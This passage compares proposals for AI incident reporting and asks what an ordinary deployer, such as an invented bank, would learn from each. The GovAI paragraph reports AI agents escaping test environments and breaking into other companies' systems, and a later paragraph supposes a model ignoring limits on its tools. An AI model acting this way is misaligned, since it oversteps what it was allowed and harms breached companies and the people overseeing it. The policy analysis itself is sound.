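Governments could solve some of these problems by law. The proposed laws differ in who would have to report incidents and, less obviously, in who would learn from the reports.

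| Proposal | Who would report | What an ordinary deployer could get back |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Organisations under a mandate, volunteers and the public | Comparable data and the findings of an independent investigator |
| Wei and Heim | Different groups through separate channels | Lessons from near misses, through a voluntary channel |
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Lessons about the models it rents, if developers share them with customers |
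| Matias and Zhang | The whole supply chain, including deployers | Common standards and cheaper reporting |
| Trout and colleagues | Policyholders, plus anyone with a severe incident | Safety advice, better-priced insurance and some public disclosures |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* that no single kind of reporting is enough. Voluntary reporting in health care missed many incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. CSET therefore proposes combining mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists, all using the same basic fields. An independent agency would investigate significant cases and recommend improvements, as transport investigators do.

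For the invented bank, the common fields and the investigations would be most useful. A published investigation could explain the cause of another bank's AI failure in far more detail than a news story. But the agency would choose significant incidents to investigate, and a wrong answer about a loan fee is unlikely to qualify.

Wei and Heim explain why one reporting system rarely serves both regulators and people who want to learn from incidents. They studied reporting in nine industries and found that systems for holding companies accountable usually make reporting mandatory, involve a regulator and can lead to penalties. Systems for learning work better when reporting is voluntary and the recipient can't punish anyone. Their reasoning favours separate channels, though they don't recommend one design. For example, a banking supervisor could require reports of severe harm, while a body without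 enforcement powers could collect reports of near misses.

Mandatory reporting can reduce harm even if companies never see one another's reports. Wei and Heim cite a study in which requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. A similar rule for AI might benefit the invented bank's customers, but the bank would have to file reports without learning anything new about its peers.

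GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, responds to the cases that summer in which AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other companies' systems. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules did not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, a trial of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, and a requirement to share lessons across the industry.

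GovAI focuses on developers, so a deployer would benefit only indirectly. If a developer found that its model sometimes ignores limits on its tools, all businesses that let the model use tools would want to know. They would find out only if "industry" includes customers as well as rival developers. The reports also wouldn't cover failures that start in a deployer's own contract lookup or product terms.

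Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab, come closest to the ordinary deployer's position. They argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, because the developer of a model that anyone can download often can't see what happens to it afterwards. They would also judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting instead of by the computing power used to train its model. These criteria might require incident reports for an assistant that can move money, even if it runs on a small model.

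Evidence from consumer products supports asking deployers to report incidents too. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. If customers treat AI the same way, the hypothetical bank will hear about far more of its assistant's failures than the developer or the regulator will. A system that asks only developers to report would miss most of those complaints unless deployers passed them on.

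Matias and Zhang also want standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards, and infrastructure that makes reporting easier. Standards would help even before a pool exists, because a deployer that keeps its log in a common format can add it to a pool later without reconstructing old cases.

Deployers could exchange the simplest figures without a new law. For example, fifteen banks could agree on one definition of an incident, count their loan conversations, and use secure addition to calculate the mean incident rate and its spread each quarter. They would need legal advice and an independent organiser, but no national database. Members could share written accounts of causes once they trusted the arrangement or had legal protection. A law would help most by granting that protection and by requiring the body that receives compulsory reports to publish exposure, system details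 and causes, with names removed.
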